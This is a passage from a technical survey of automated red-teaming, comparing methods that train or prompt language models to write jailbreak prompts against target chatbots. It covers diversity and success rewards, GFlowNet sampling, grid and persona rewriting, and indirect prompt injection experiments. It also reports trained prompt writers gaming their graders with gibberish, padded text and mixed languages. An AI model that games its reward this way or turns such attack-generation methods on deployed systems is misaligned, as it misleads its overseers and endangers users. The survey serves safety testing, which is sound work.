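Thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 produced success rates of 87%, 69% and 49%. At each level, *DiveR-CT* had more variety than the curiosity method on every measure reported in the main comparison. That comparison changes both the constraint and the novelty formula, but other runs in the paper separate the two. When both methods compared prompts with the whole archive and succeeded 69% of the time, the score for effectively distinct prompts was 0.084 under the weighted sum and 0.117 under the constraint. When both used the 16 nearest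 neighbours and succeeded about 48% of the time, the scores were 0.102 and 0.128. So the constraint raised the score with either formula, and by more than the choice of neighbours did. All of these runs used GPT-2 models.

The grader's limits are another reason not to maximise success. A toxicity score of 0.96 instead of 0.83 often means only that the classifier is more confident, and a person might rank the two replies the other way round. A writer trained to gain the last few hundredths may only be learning the classifier's quirks. To test this, Zhao and colleagues regraded all the prompts with a second classifier not used in training. Plain reinforcement learning had a much lower success rate under the second classifier. *DiveR-CT* kept a higher rate than the curiosity method at all three levels, though its rate also fell more when it aimed for a higher level.

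When trained with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that covers more topics than the original one, *DiveR-CT* found prompts about cybersecurity that had not appeared before. The other methods, trained with the same classifier, did not find them.

### A threshold for every response

A stricter version applies the threshold to each output. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one for getting a model to give several different good answers in general chat, creative writing and scientific ideas. For each question, the model writes six responses, one under each of six numbered roles, and a reward model scores their quality. Only a response that reaches the required quality earns an extra reward for being different, equal to its distance from the nearest of the other five.

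The quality threshold varies with the question. For each question, the training program scores five responses from the untrained model and sets the threshold at the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the best. Hard questions therefore get lower thresholds than easy ones. A similar method would suit prompt writers, since a single threshold may be trivial to meet for one request and impossible to meet for another.

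The experiment also tested a weighted sum of quality and diversity as the reward. With a diversity weight of 1, variety rose much less than with the threshold. With weights of 10 and 100, it rose a lot, but the model became less accurate on general tests when it answered under its numbered roles. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied responses, but accuracy under the roles collapsed. Rewarding quality alone produced less varied responses than the untrained model gave when assigned the six roles.

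A threshold works well only if the score it relies on is accurate. Even with this threshold in place, the model sometimes learned to mix languages within a response, which increased measured diversity but lowered quality, and the designers had to add a separate penalty for it. A hard threshold also treats a response just below it as worthless and one just above it as fully eligible, so small grading errors matter most near the threshold.

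With a pass/fail grader, rewarding novelty only after success is the same as multiplying the novelty score by the success score, because the success score is either 0 or 1.

### Multiplying the scores

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies a quality score by a diversity score so that the designer doesn't have to choose how to weight them. Doubling every diversity score would double every product and leave their ranking unchanged, but it could change the ranking if the scores were added. To add the scores instead, the experimenters first had to rescale both to the same mean and spread.

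Products are sensitive to the lowest value a factor can take, and raising that value makes the factor matter less. Suppose the designer rescales novelty to run from 0.5 to 1, so that 0.1 becomes 0.55 and 0.6 becomes 0.8. The products are then 0.495 for A and 0.48 for C, so the writer gets a higher reward for repeating itself. If the lowest success score is zero, a prompt that fails completely gets no reward however new it is, which leaves the writer without guidance when almost everything fails.

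Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, use a product of four factors:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{closeness}}\times R_{\text{difference}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

The second factor keeps a prompt close to an example given to the writer, and the third rewards it for differing from the writer's earlier attempts at the same goal. The OpenAI team multiplied the factors so that the writer could not neglect any aim to pursue the others. They also found that training suffers when a factor gets too close to zero.

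The team added the length factor because the writer had been making its prompts look original by adding arbitrary text. Short prompts keep their full reward. Length mattered less to the team than the other aims, so the factor never falls below 0.5, and long prompts lose at most half their reward. The penalty also favours simple prompts, which real users are more likely to write.

### The OpenAI comparison

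The 2024 experiment is mainly of historical interest, since it tested prompt-writing models the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. Its goals came from a public collection of harmful requests that people had written to test a chatbot. A language model turned each request into a specific goal and a yes/no question for grading. The prompt-writing models trained on 5,000 goals, then made ten attempts at each of 654 others.

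A general moderation classifier labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. Beutel and colleagues also checked how often replies met the goal given to the writer. The table shows the average over three training runs for each trained method, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Method | Variety (mean cosine distance) | Success rate | Success at the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer with one example | 0.24 | 0.01 | not given |
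| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Goal grader and closeness, no difference reward | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Multi-step, rewarded for difference | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Multi-step, rewarded for different style | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.03 |

The multi-step methods clearly scored best on the usual two measures. They recovered more than half of the untrained writer's variety and still succeeded about 80% of the time or more. The curiosity reward produced less variety and was erratic. A spread of 0.42 around an average of 0.69 suggests that at least one of its three runs mostly failed. Human readers found its prompts fairly uniform, despite the measured gain in variety.

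The difference is hard to attribute to the product itself, because the multi-step methods also used specific goals, an example to stay close to and several attempts in a row. The curiosity method's reward included none of these. The curiosity method also compared each prompt with only the last ten batches instead of the full archive.

In the last column, where a reply had to meet the assigned goal, success fell to between 0 and 0.15. Plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity method got no reward for meeting the goal, so their low scores are unsurprising. The other three methods did get that reward but still mostly ignored the goal. A writer that keeps targeting the same few behaviours, whichever of the 654 goals it receives, loses most of the variety those goals were meant to supply.

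The likely cause is that $R_{\text{success}}$, one factor in the product, was itself an average of the moderation score and the goal grader's score, so a prompt that drew an unsafe reply on the wrong subject could still get 0.5. Beutel and colleagues report that the writers often optimised the moderation score and largely neglected the goal. Multiplying the two scores would have given such a prompt no reward, but rewards would also have been much rarer, which might have made training harder.

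A second experiment, on indirect prompt injection, supports this explanation. In these attacks, an instruction hidden in a web page or other outside text gets the target to do something its user did not ask for. There is no general classifier for these attacks, so the goal grader alone determined the success score. The trained writers met their goals 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained writer.

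### Sampling in proportion to reward

Some methods seek variety without a novelty bonus. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximise the average reward. If success is the reward in the earlier example, a writer trained this way should produce A 56% of the time, C 38% and B 6%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, were the first to train a prompt writer in this way. Their reward is

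$$R(x)=s(x)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $s(x)$ is the geometric mean of the toxicity scores of several responses, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how sharply the reward favours toxicity and natural wording. To make probability follow reward, training minimises

$$\big(\log Z+\log\pi(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The program cannot compute it, so it learns an estimate. If the expression is zero for every prompt, then $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$, as intended. This loss lowers the probability of even the most successful prompt once the writer produces it more often than its reward warrants, which a policy-gradient update does not do.

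With $\gamma=1$, the ideal distribution is the same one that ordinary training with a drift penalty would reach if the reward were the logarithm of $s(x)$. It therefore also favours prompts to which the reference model assigns high probability, even when others score about as well. Lee and colleagues list two readable prompts with nearly equal toxicity scores whose reference terms differ by 57 on a logarithmic scale. A perfectly trained writer would produce one of them more than $10^{24}$ times as often as the other. The difference from ordinary training is that this method can learn from stored prompts as well as fresh ones.

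The parameter $\beta$ also strongly affects how much more a high toxicity score counts than a lower one. A score of 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as one of 0.6 at $\beta=1$, and 58 times as much at $\beta=0.1$. In experiments, the writer's prompts tended to lose either variety or success as $\beta$ changed.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected the prompts from training that met minimum levels of toxicity and fluency, went back to the original model, and trained it to imitate all these prompts equally. So a prompt that barely qualified had the same weight as the best one, much as it would under a success threshold. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly two days for the first.

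Against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, the first stage alone succeeded 12% of the time, and the two stages together succeeded 85% of the time. An older policy-gradient method reached 98%, but its prompts were almost identical to each other. On Llama-2-7b-chat, none of those prompts worked, while the two-stage writer's prompts worked 27% of the time.

The curiosity method found nothing against either model. This result probably understates how well weighted sums can work, because Hong and colleagues did find prompts that worked on LLaMA-2, with a different classifier. But it shows how badly one setting of the weights can fail on a resistant target. Zhao and colleagues instead criticise the GFlowNet approach, arguing that it relies on an initial collection of human-written harmful prompts and does little to encourage the prompt-writing model to search for kinds of success that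 nobody has found yet.

### Removing the unstable estimate

The learned estimate of $Z$ makes training unstable, and a writer with a bad estimate can collapse onto a few prompts after all. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove it by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

$Z$ would appear in both probabilities, so it cancels. If A has 1.5 times the reward of C but the writer produces A three times as often as C, the loss is $(\log 2)^2$, about 0.48, and training shifts probability from A to C.

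Two other changes deal with unreliable rewards. The program skips any pair whose log rewards differ by less than 0.5, because such a small gap may be due to chance in the particular response. It would skip A and C, because their rewards differ by a factor of 1.5 and the cutoff is about 1.65. It still compares both with B, which is enough to determine their proper shares. In general, the ideal distribution stays the same as long as a chain of usable comparisons links every prompt to every other.

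The last change replaces the reference model's factor with a fluency threshold. The program averages the log-probabilities of the seven least likely tokens in a prompt under the reference model. If the average is too low, the prompt gets no reward. Otherwise, the reference model does not affect the reward.

Kwon and colleagues trained prompt-writing models with 1.5 billion parameters against a target of the same size, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They sampled 1,024 prompts from each method and grouped the successful ones by meaning.

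| Method | Clusters of successful prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning (PPO) | 3 | 91.7% |
| PPO with curiosity reward | 4 | 36.8% |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 17.7 | 93.8% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75.3 | 7.4% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% |

The stabilised version, Stable-GFlowNet, produced by far the most clusters, but its prompts were not the most varied on average. Their mean diversity was 0.48, against 0.80 for Jailbreak-R1, a larger prompt-writing model that had not trained on this target. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successful prompts, nearly all in separate clusters, while Stable-GFlowNet had about 950, or seven per cluster. Which result is better depends on whether many failed attempts are acceptable.

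The fluency threshold seems to have contributed most. With the pairwise loss, multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability gave 20 clusters, and using the threshold instead gave 108. Without fluency control, the writer learned to exploit the classifier with gibberish and found no successful prompts. The pairwise formula on its own was no better than subtracting the batch's mean or median, which gave 106 and 110 clusters. Skipping the unreliable pairs raised the count from 108 to 121, which Kwon and colleagues see as the main benefit of using pairs.

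The team also compared methods in a way that does not depend on how clusters are counted. They trained copies of the target to refuse the prompts one method had found, then tried another method's prompts on them. A copy trained against the earlier GFlowNet's prompts still failed on 22.5% of the new method's prompts, while a copy trained against the new method's prompts failed on 0.03% of the GFlowNet's. The new prompts evidently covered most of the weaknesses the old ones had exploited, as well as others the old ones had missed.

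### Training a series of prompt writers

Another option is to let each writer settle on a narrow range of prompts, then train a new writer to produce different ones. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) does this with writers that receive a description of the behaviour to elicit, either an exact piece of text or a criterion such as support for a particular false belief. The behaviours are therefore fixed in advance, and the method looks for new ways to elicit them.

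The writer first learns to infer prompts from responses, using ordinary prompts and the target's responses to them. Direct preference optimisation then takes two prompts for the same behaviour and makes the writer more likely to produce the one that elicits it better. At this stage, some writers converged on a single strategy, asking the target to repeat the desired text.

The next rounds apply the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956 that builds its solution as an average of simpler ones. Each round trains a new writer, starting again from the one that learned to work backwards, with the reward

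$$\log p(y|x)-\lambda\log\bar\pi(x|y)$$

The first term is the log-probability that the target gives the desired response $y$. In the second, $\bar\pi$ is the average of the writers from earlier rounds, so a prompt loses reward if those writers would have been likely to produce it. One experiment used $\lambda=0.5$. At that value, a prompt that is 10,000 times less likely than another under $\bar\pi$ gets the same reward if the target is 100 times less likely to respond to it with $y$.

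Because its terms are logarithms, this weighted sum amounts to multiplying the response's probability by a power of the prompt's rarity. It measures novelty without an archive of texts or an embedding. A prompt counts as old if an earlier writer model would readily have produced it, even if it never did. The drawback is that a prompt can be unlikely without being a new idea, for instance because it contains misspellings. The example printed for the third round contains several.

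The four successive writers succeeded against Llama-3.1 8B on 98%, 88%, 80% and 86% of 50 harmful requests, taking the best of 25 prompts for each request. Each writer was quite narrow, with an entropy between 0.29 and 0.55. Together, they had an entropy of 2.08 and succeeded on 98% of requests. Later rounds found other approaches that worked nearly as well as the first.

Li and colleagues also tried to elicit 3,600 common misconceptions. The combined writers succeeded on 85% of them with 25 prompts per misconception, barely more than the 84% from the first round alone. Pooling all 75 prompts from three rounds raised the figure to 93%, though tripling the number of attempts would help even if every round used the same approach. The grader was lenient in at least one printed case. It was supposed to detect support for the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, but it accepted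 the target's continuation of a first-person vampire story.

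## How new prompts are derived from existing ones

The instruction given to a prompt writer usually contains a seed prompt, an existing text that the writer uses to derive a new prompt. Methods differ in how much of the seed they keep. Suppose a developer wants factual questions that the target gets wrong, and one of the seeds is "What is the capital of Australia?" This harmless question also appears among the examples of Beutel and colleagues.

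### Continuing a text or a list

Hong and colleagues tie the new prompt only loosely to its seed, keeping the opening words and leaving the rest open. In their film-review task, the seed was the first four words of a review, because both models tended to add nothing new to longer seeds. If the Australian question were cut the same way, the seed would be "What is the capital", and the writer might continue with "of the country with the most lakes?"

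For the instruction task, the three seed instructions were drawn at random from a public collection. Given a question about Australia, a request for a poem and a request for a recipe, the prompt-writing model might add "Name three rivers in Asia". The new prompt doesn't need to reuse any of the seeds' words, but only to be another short request to an assistant. One of the collections holds about 15,000 instructions, enough for more than 500 billion different sets of three, so the model almost never gets the same input twice. But the reward doesn't depend on how the new prompt relates to its seeds, so only the novelty terms discourage the model from repeating itself.

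### Rewriting one example

Beutel and colleagues use the seed as an anchor. The writer's instruction states a goal, gives one example of a prompt for it and asks for a different prompt. If $s$ is the cosine similarity between the new prompt and the example, the closeness factor in the reward is

$$R_{\text{closeness}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.75)}}$$

A new prompt with a similarity of 0.85 to an example scores 0.73 for closeness, and one with a similarity of 0.65 scores 0.27. An exact copy scores 0.92, so closeness alone would favour copying. But the examples hardly ever succeed, so a copy scores badly on the success factor. The writer therefore has to make a small change to an example. For instance, "Which city is Australia's capital?" keeps the topic and the task and changes only the wording.

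Seeds for this method are easy to produce because they only have to be varied, not effective. The OpenAI team generated some by showing a language model two sample questions and asking for 200 more.

In a test with one run per setting, the closeness factor mattered more than the goal-specific grader. A writer trained with that grader but without the closeness factor behaved much like one trained by plain reinforcement learning. Adding the closeness factor clearly increased variety.

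### Writing with earlier attempts in view

In the multi-step version, the writer makes several attempts at the same goal, five in training and ten in testing. After each attempt, the program reports whether it succeeded, with a warning if it was too similar to earlier ones, and adds an instruction to write a different prompt. All of this stays in the writer's input for later attempts.

A capable target knows the capital of Australia, so the first rewrite fails. The writer might then ask whether Melbourne was ever the capital, and then where the Australian parliament met in 1920 (Melbourne). These questions keep the same subject but change the task from recalling a well-known fact to matching a less familiar one to the right period.

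From the second attempt on, the difference factor is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt in the series, rescaled within the batch. An attempt of average difference for its batch gets 0.5, and the warning appears below that value, however little the attempts in the batch vary. For simplicity, Beutel and colleagues chose not to count rewards for later attempts towards earlier ones, so training doesn't teach the writer to use one attempt to prepare the next.

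Writers trained without the difference reward received the same requests for new prompts during testing, but their output became no more varied over the ten attempts. For the Australian question, one such writer's tenth prompt was identical to its first. A writer trained with the difference reward did change its prompt between the first and tenth attempts, though mostly in the wording.

In one test in *GPT-Red* (2026), the prompt-writing model works through ten tasks, choosing which to try next and using lessons from each attempt in later ones, including attempts at other tasks.

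### Close to the seed, far from earlier attempts

The OpenAI design rewards only the first attempt in a series for staying close to its seed, and only the later attempts for being different. The two rewards don't conflict because they never apply to the same prompt. Varied seeds lie far apart, so rewarding closeness keeps the first attempts far apart too. The difference reward then spreads the attempts around each seed.

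If embeddings have length 1 and every seed gets the same number of attempts, the average cosine distance between two randomly drawn prompts (counting the chance of drawing the same one twice) splits exactly into these two kinds of spread:

$$D_{\text{all}}=D_{\text{same seed}}+\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\|\mu_s-\mu\|^2$$

The first term is the average distance between prompts from the same seed. In the second term, $S$ is the number of seeds, $\mu_s$ is the mean embedding of the prompts from seed $s$, and $\mu$ is the mean embedding of all prompts.

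An overall diversity score doesn't show whether a writer's prompts differ between seeds or within each seed. For example, suppose there are two seeds and two prompts, P and Q, whose embeddings are at right angles. One writer always produces P for the first seed and Q for the second, so all of its diversity comes from differences between seeds. Another ignores the seeds and alternates between P and Q for both, so all of its diversity comes from differences within each seed. Both writers score 0.5 overall.

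Varied seeds don't guarantee variety around each seed. Tava's writer narrowed its prompts for each request despite receiving many different ones.

The multi-step design still allows one kind of repetition. Each series starts with an empty archive, so a writer could use the same ten tactics for every seed and still get the full difference reward. Keeping prompts close to the seed does little to prevent this, because prompts on different subjects can share a template and remain close to their own examples. Beutel and colleagues added the series because they had seen their single-step writers reuse templates in this way. An archive shared by all seeds, like the one Hong and colleagues keep, would at least reduce the reward for repeated wording.

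### Filling a grid of categories

An older approach derives new prompts from the archive. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) arranges the archive as a grid whose dimensions are features the designer chooses, such as topic and length. Each cell holds the best prompt so far for one combination of features. The scheme comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search method. An ordinary Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters rewrites prompts as instructed, so no model is trained to write them.

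In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. The rewriting model changes the prompt once for each feature. If the result shares too much wording with its parent, the program discards it. Otherwise the target responds to the new prompt, and a judge model compares that response with the response to the cell's current prompt. The program then stores the more effective prompt in the cell.

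Samvelyan and colleagues applied this to trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model gets wrong, with topic, question word and length as features. The Australian question belongs in the cell for short geography questions with "what". Suppose the target is the cell for long music questions with "who". Changing the topic gives "What is the national anthem of Australia?", and changing the question word then gives "Who wrote the national anthem of Australia?" Lengthening that could give "Who wrote the song that replaced 'God Save the Queen' as Australia's national anthem in 1984?", which keeps only the country from the seed.

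Reusing old questions helps. The method filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch. Its questions were also harder for the target model and overlapped less in wording. The version without reuse left gaps mainly among the short questions.

In the safety experiments, removing the check against near-copies raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised word overlap among the stored prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, because the same effective prompts ended up in many cells.

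A full grid doesn't guarantee that the prompts are varied, because the program files each new prompt under the cell it was written for without checking that it belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer this to using a classifier, which might misfile prompts, and it also keeps the rewriting model from leaving out whole categories. The method also only searches for differences the designer thought of. If the target model fails on questions containing a double negative, a grid of topics and lengths has no cell for such questions, so the search will find the failure only by accident.

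### Rewriting as someone else

A persona is a less rigid way to vary a prompt. It is a short description of a person, with details such as age, job, habits and aims. A language model rewrites the seed as that person might put it. For a yoga instructor, the Australian question could become "I'm booking a retreat in Australia's capital, so which airport do I fly to?" The target needs nearly the same fact to answer, but the situation and purpose are new.

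Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, added personas to *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor to the grid method. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, tested the idea on six target models. They either fixed one persona for a whole run or generated personas during it. To generate one, a language model proposes a new persona, rates how well it and the current one suit the prompt, and keeps the one with the higher rating. The ratings don't depend on the target's responses, and the method doesn't train the rewriting model.

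The table gives averages over the six targets. Variety is one minus the overlap in single words.

| Rewriting method | Success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Grid method alone | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Fixed expert, political strategist | 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Fixed expert, historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Fixed ordinary user, stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Fixed ordinary user, yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
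| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Both fixed expert personas raised success and lowered variety, probably because all the prompts in a run drew on one persona's vocabulary. Generated personas improved both, though the gain in success was tiny for personas of ordinary users. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the responses. A new persona almost automatically brings new words, so the higher variety on this measure is unsurprising. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of real people's experience.

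The 2025 version also tried to measure how varied the changes to the seeds were. It subtracted each seed's embedding from the embedding of the successful prompt derived from it, then averaged the distances between these differences. A writer that made the same small change to every seed would correctly score near zero, but one that turned every seed into the same prompt would score the average distance between the seeds, which is about 1.41 for unrelated seeds with embeddings of length 1. The grid method alone scored 1.65 and the best persona 1.85, so much of either score may come from the variety of the seeds.

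### The limit set by what the writer samples

Every trained prompt writer learns only from prompts it has produced, so a behaviour that none of those prompts elicits earns no success reward. A writer that would produce a working prompt once in a million attempts has about a 90% chance of producing none in 100,000 attempts.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured this limit in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), using a setting where they controlled how rare the right action was. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit, with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works four times out of five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. When that happens in 5% of games, a player should switch to the hammer after two failures with the key. The team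 varied how often the training games included this switch, then used GRPO to reward the models for getting out in time.

When the games showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Training even reduced the small probability that the models gave to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

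One number, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

$$\sum_{g}\left[1-(1-q_g)^N\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts per group and $q_g$ is the untrained model's chance of winning by switching in a single attempt at that group's puzzle. Over 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

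The count is higher with many small groups than with a few large ones. Suppose $q$ is 2% for one puzzle in twenty and zero for the others, and the budget is 102,400 attempts, as in the experiment. The expected count is about 99 with groups of 4 but only about 20 with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds nothing to the count. In the experiment, the model learned the switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4, and in only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. This suggests using many seeds with a few attempts each when writing prompts.

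Some switches that seem out of reach can be learned with more attempts. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. The formula predicts that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original number of attempts for a 50% chance of being learned.

The rule that training strengthens only what the model samples is also approximate. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from other obstacles to switch after repeated failures. A prompt writer may likewise learn a tactic on some seeds and apply it to seeds where it had never tried that tactic.

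The mechanism applies to real prompt writers, at least those trained by GRPO on pass/fail success alone, since a group in which every attempt fails produces no success signal for them either. The figure of 35 probably doesn't apply, because the models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, they had to learn one kind of action, and the team tested only variants of GRPO. The team also looked at OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough for the training experiment. A graded reward may make learning easier than it was in the puzzles, because a response that goes slightly wrong can guide the writer towards one that goes badly wrong.

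### Changing what the writer samples

The sampled prompts can change even when every prompt in a group fails. If the reward is a weighted sum of success and novelty, the more novel prompts still score higher, so training moves the prompt writer away from what it has already tried. Multiplying the two, or rewarding novelty only above a success threshold, gives little or no such help. Even with a sum, the novelty reward doesn't direct the writer towards the missing behaviour, because a prompt can differ from earlier ones in a great many ways.

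Fresh seeds can have a larger effect because the probability of a prompt depends on the seed. Suppose a prompt normally has a one in a million chance of appearing, but a one in a hundred chance with the right kind of seed, and one seed in a hundred is the right kind. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, so 100,000 attempts should produce about ten such prompts, compared with 0.1 at the normal rate.

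*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate, much larger model to write seeds for its prompt writer. For each goal, the larger model writes specific examples and different ways of making the request. Together these gave 36,220 inputs for training the prompt writer, which has 8 billion parameters. The goals are fixed and the reward has no novelty term, so the variety has to come from the seeds. Trained versions of the prompt writer succeeded more often than the untrained one, including on goals excluded from training, where separate detectors graded the results. The larger model can write seeds for a new goal from a plain-language description alone, but the prompt writer won't get seeds of any kind that the larger model never produces.

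Seeds can also change during training. In *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this to improve a model rather than test it. For each prompt, they sample several responses and subtract the average or worst score from the best. Prompts with a large gap are more likely to become seeds. A language model writes variations on the seeds, and these join a random selection of the existing prompts. One round raised the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 51.6% to 60.1%. Training on new prompts written mostly by people gave 59.8%.

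A tester who borrowed this method would have to change how it selects seeds. If the target answers a prompt equally badly every time, the gap is zero, so the prompt never becomes a seed, even though the tester is looking for such consistent failures.

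## New wording and new behaviour: what text distance measures

All of these methods turn seeds into prompts with different text. Many novelty rewards then score only the text, by word overlap or embedding distance. What testers want is new behaviour from the target. To get from one to the other, they have to assume two things:

1. Prompts whose texts lie far apart set different tasks.
2. Different tasks draw on different behaviour in the target.

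If both hold, a writer rewarded for distance should keep reaching new behaviour. Both can have exceptions, because the reward only needs to be right on average. But exceptions matter more in training than in a fixed collection of texts. People who write prompts for their own purposes produce misleading pairs only by accident, while training leads a writer to produce more of whatever scores well, including misleading pairs. The argument therefore also depends on the link between distance and behaviour holding as training increases distance.

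### Distance and task

Three harmless pairs show how text and task can come apart.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Two-word sequences the second repeats | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 48 + 27? | If 27 people join a group of 48, how many are there altogether? | None | The wording |
| Write the word "lemon" backwards | Write the word "lemon" in French | 3 of 5 | The skill |
| Name a planet larger than Earth | Name a planet smaller than Earth | 3 of 5 | Every correct answer |

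A reward for low word overlap is highest for the second version of the sum, even though it asks for the same addition. The reward is lower for the change from spelling to translation, and no higher for the two questions about planets, even though no planet correctly answers both.

Embeddings should handle the sum better, because paraphrases usually lie close together, but they represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on numerical details in text and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), numbers that share digits or word pieces often get more similar embeddings than numbers close in value. A writer may therefore get some credit for novelty by asking for 61 + 35 next, even though it takes the same skill.

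Reversals of meaning are even harder to detect. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have a high cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared versions of a long sentence from a grant notice, which said that extra funding may be available. Adding "very well" after "may" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so by this measure the negation was a smaller change than the two added words.

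Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, used nine embedding setups to compare reversals and faithful restatements of the same 20 texts. In ordinary writing, a reversal keeps most of the original words, while a full restatement keeps hardly any. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding further than the reversal did, between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far. In a separate test, an instruction to withhold a trial drug from participants with a certain symptom had a similarity of 0.96 to an instruction to administer it.

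Embedding distance partly reflects meaning. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with equal word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. With the two best models, a reversal was further from the original than a paraphrase 79% to 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. These test sets had only ten pairs per condition. But a prompt writer has no reason to hold word overlap constant, and if it writes as people do, it will earn more reward by rewording a prompt than by reversing its meaning.

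### Task and behaviour

Even if text distance did reflect differences between tasks, the target might fail many different tasks for the same reason. A model that adds badly may get a question about train times, a recipe scaled up for nine guests and a football league table all wrong, although their subjects are far apart. The writer would then receive three novelty rewards for finding one weakness.

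*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) tested whether models perform similarly on prompts with similar meanings. It found a significant relationship on only one benchmark, CNN/Daily Mail, in which models summarise news articles. On ANLI, where a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, models tended to perform similarly on prompts that were difficult for similar reasons, such as requiring mathematics. The paper suggests that the kind of reasoning a prompt requires can matter more for performance than the prompt's meaning.

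Nearly identical prompts can also get different results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four easy prompts, many with images. The prompts in a family differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but they test the same skill at the same difficulty. The five best models were right in 96% to 98% of single attempts. With four attempts at each prompt, or 16 per family, they were right at least once in every family, but right all 16 times in only 85.8% of families on average. Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family.

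Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so such inconsistency is probably rarer among ordinary prompts. Where it occurs, a distance reward is almost zero for the small edit that changes the target's answer from right to wrong.

Text distance is still useful for finding broad differences. Prompts about cooking and prompts about computer security lie far apart and usually call on different knowledge. *DiveR-CT*, which rewards text distance, found cybersecurity prompts that the methods it was compared with had missed. It is less clear whether text distance captures finer differences in the skill a task needs or the tactic a prompt uses.

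### Surface and approach in mathematics

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that trained prompt writers with GFlowNets, used mathematics problems to test whether the usual measures can detect such finer differences. Their paper, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, separates the surface of a solution (its wording, notation and layout) from its approach. Two correct solutions to a problem take different approaches if they differ substantially in their mathematical tools, in how they set the problem up, or in their viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry.

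Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of correct solutions, four pairs for each of 20 problems. Two people labelled each pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% on intermediate algebra but only 67% on geometry and on counting and probability, so the human labels are a less reliable standard for those last two subjects.

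The team compared these labels with two distances, one based on shared two-word sequences and the other on embeddings. Both distances were sometimes large between solutions that used the same method and small between solutions that used different methods. In one case, two solutions used the discriminant but arranged the algebra differently, while a third used a different method in similar notation. By both measures, the two discriminant solutions were further apart than the pair with different methods.

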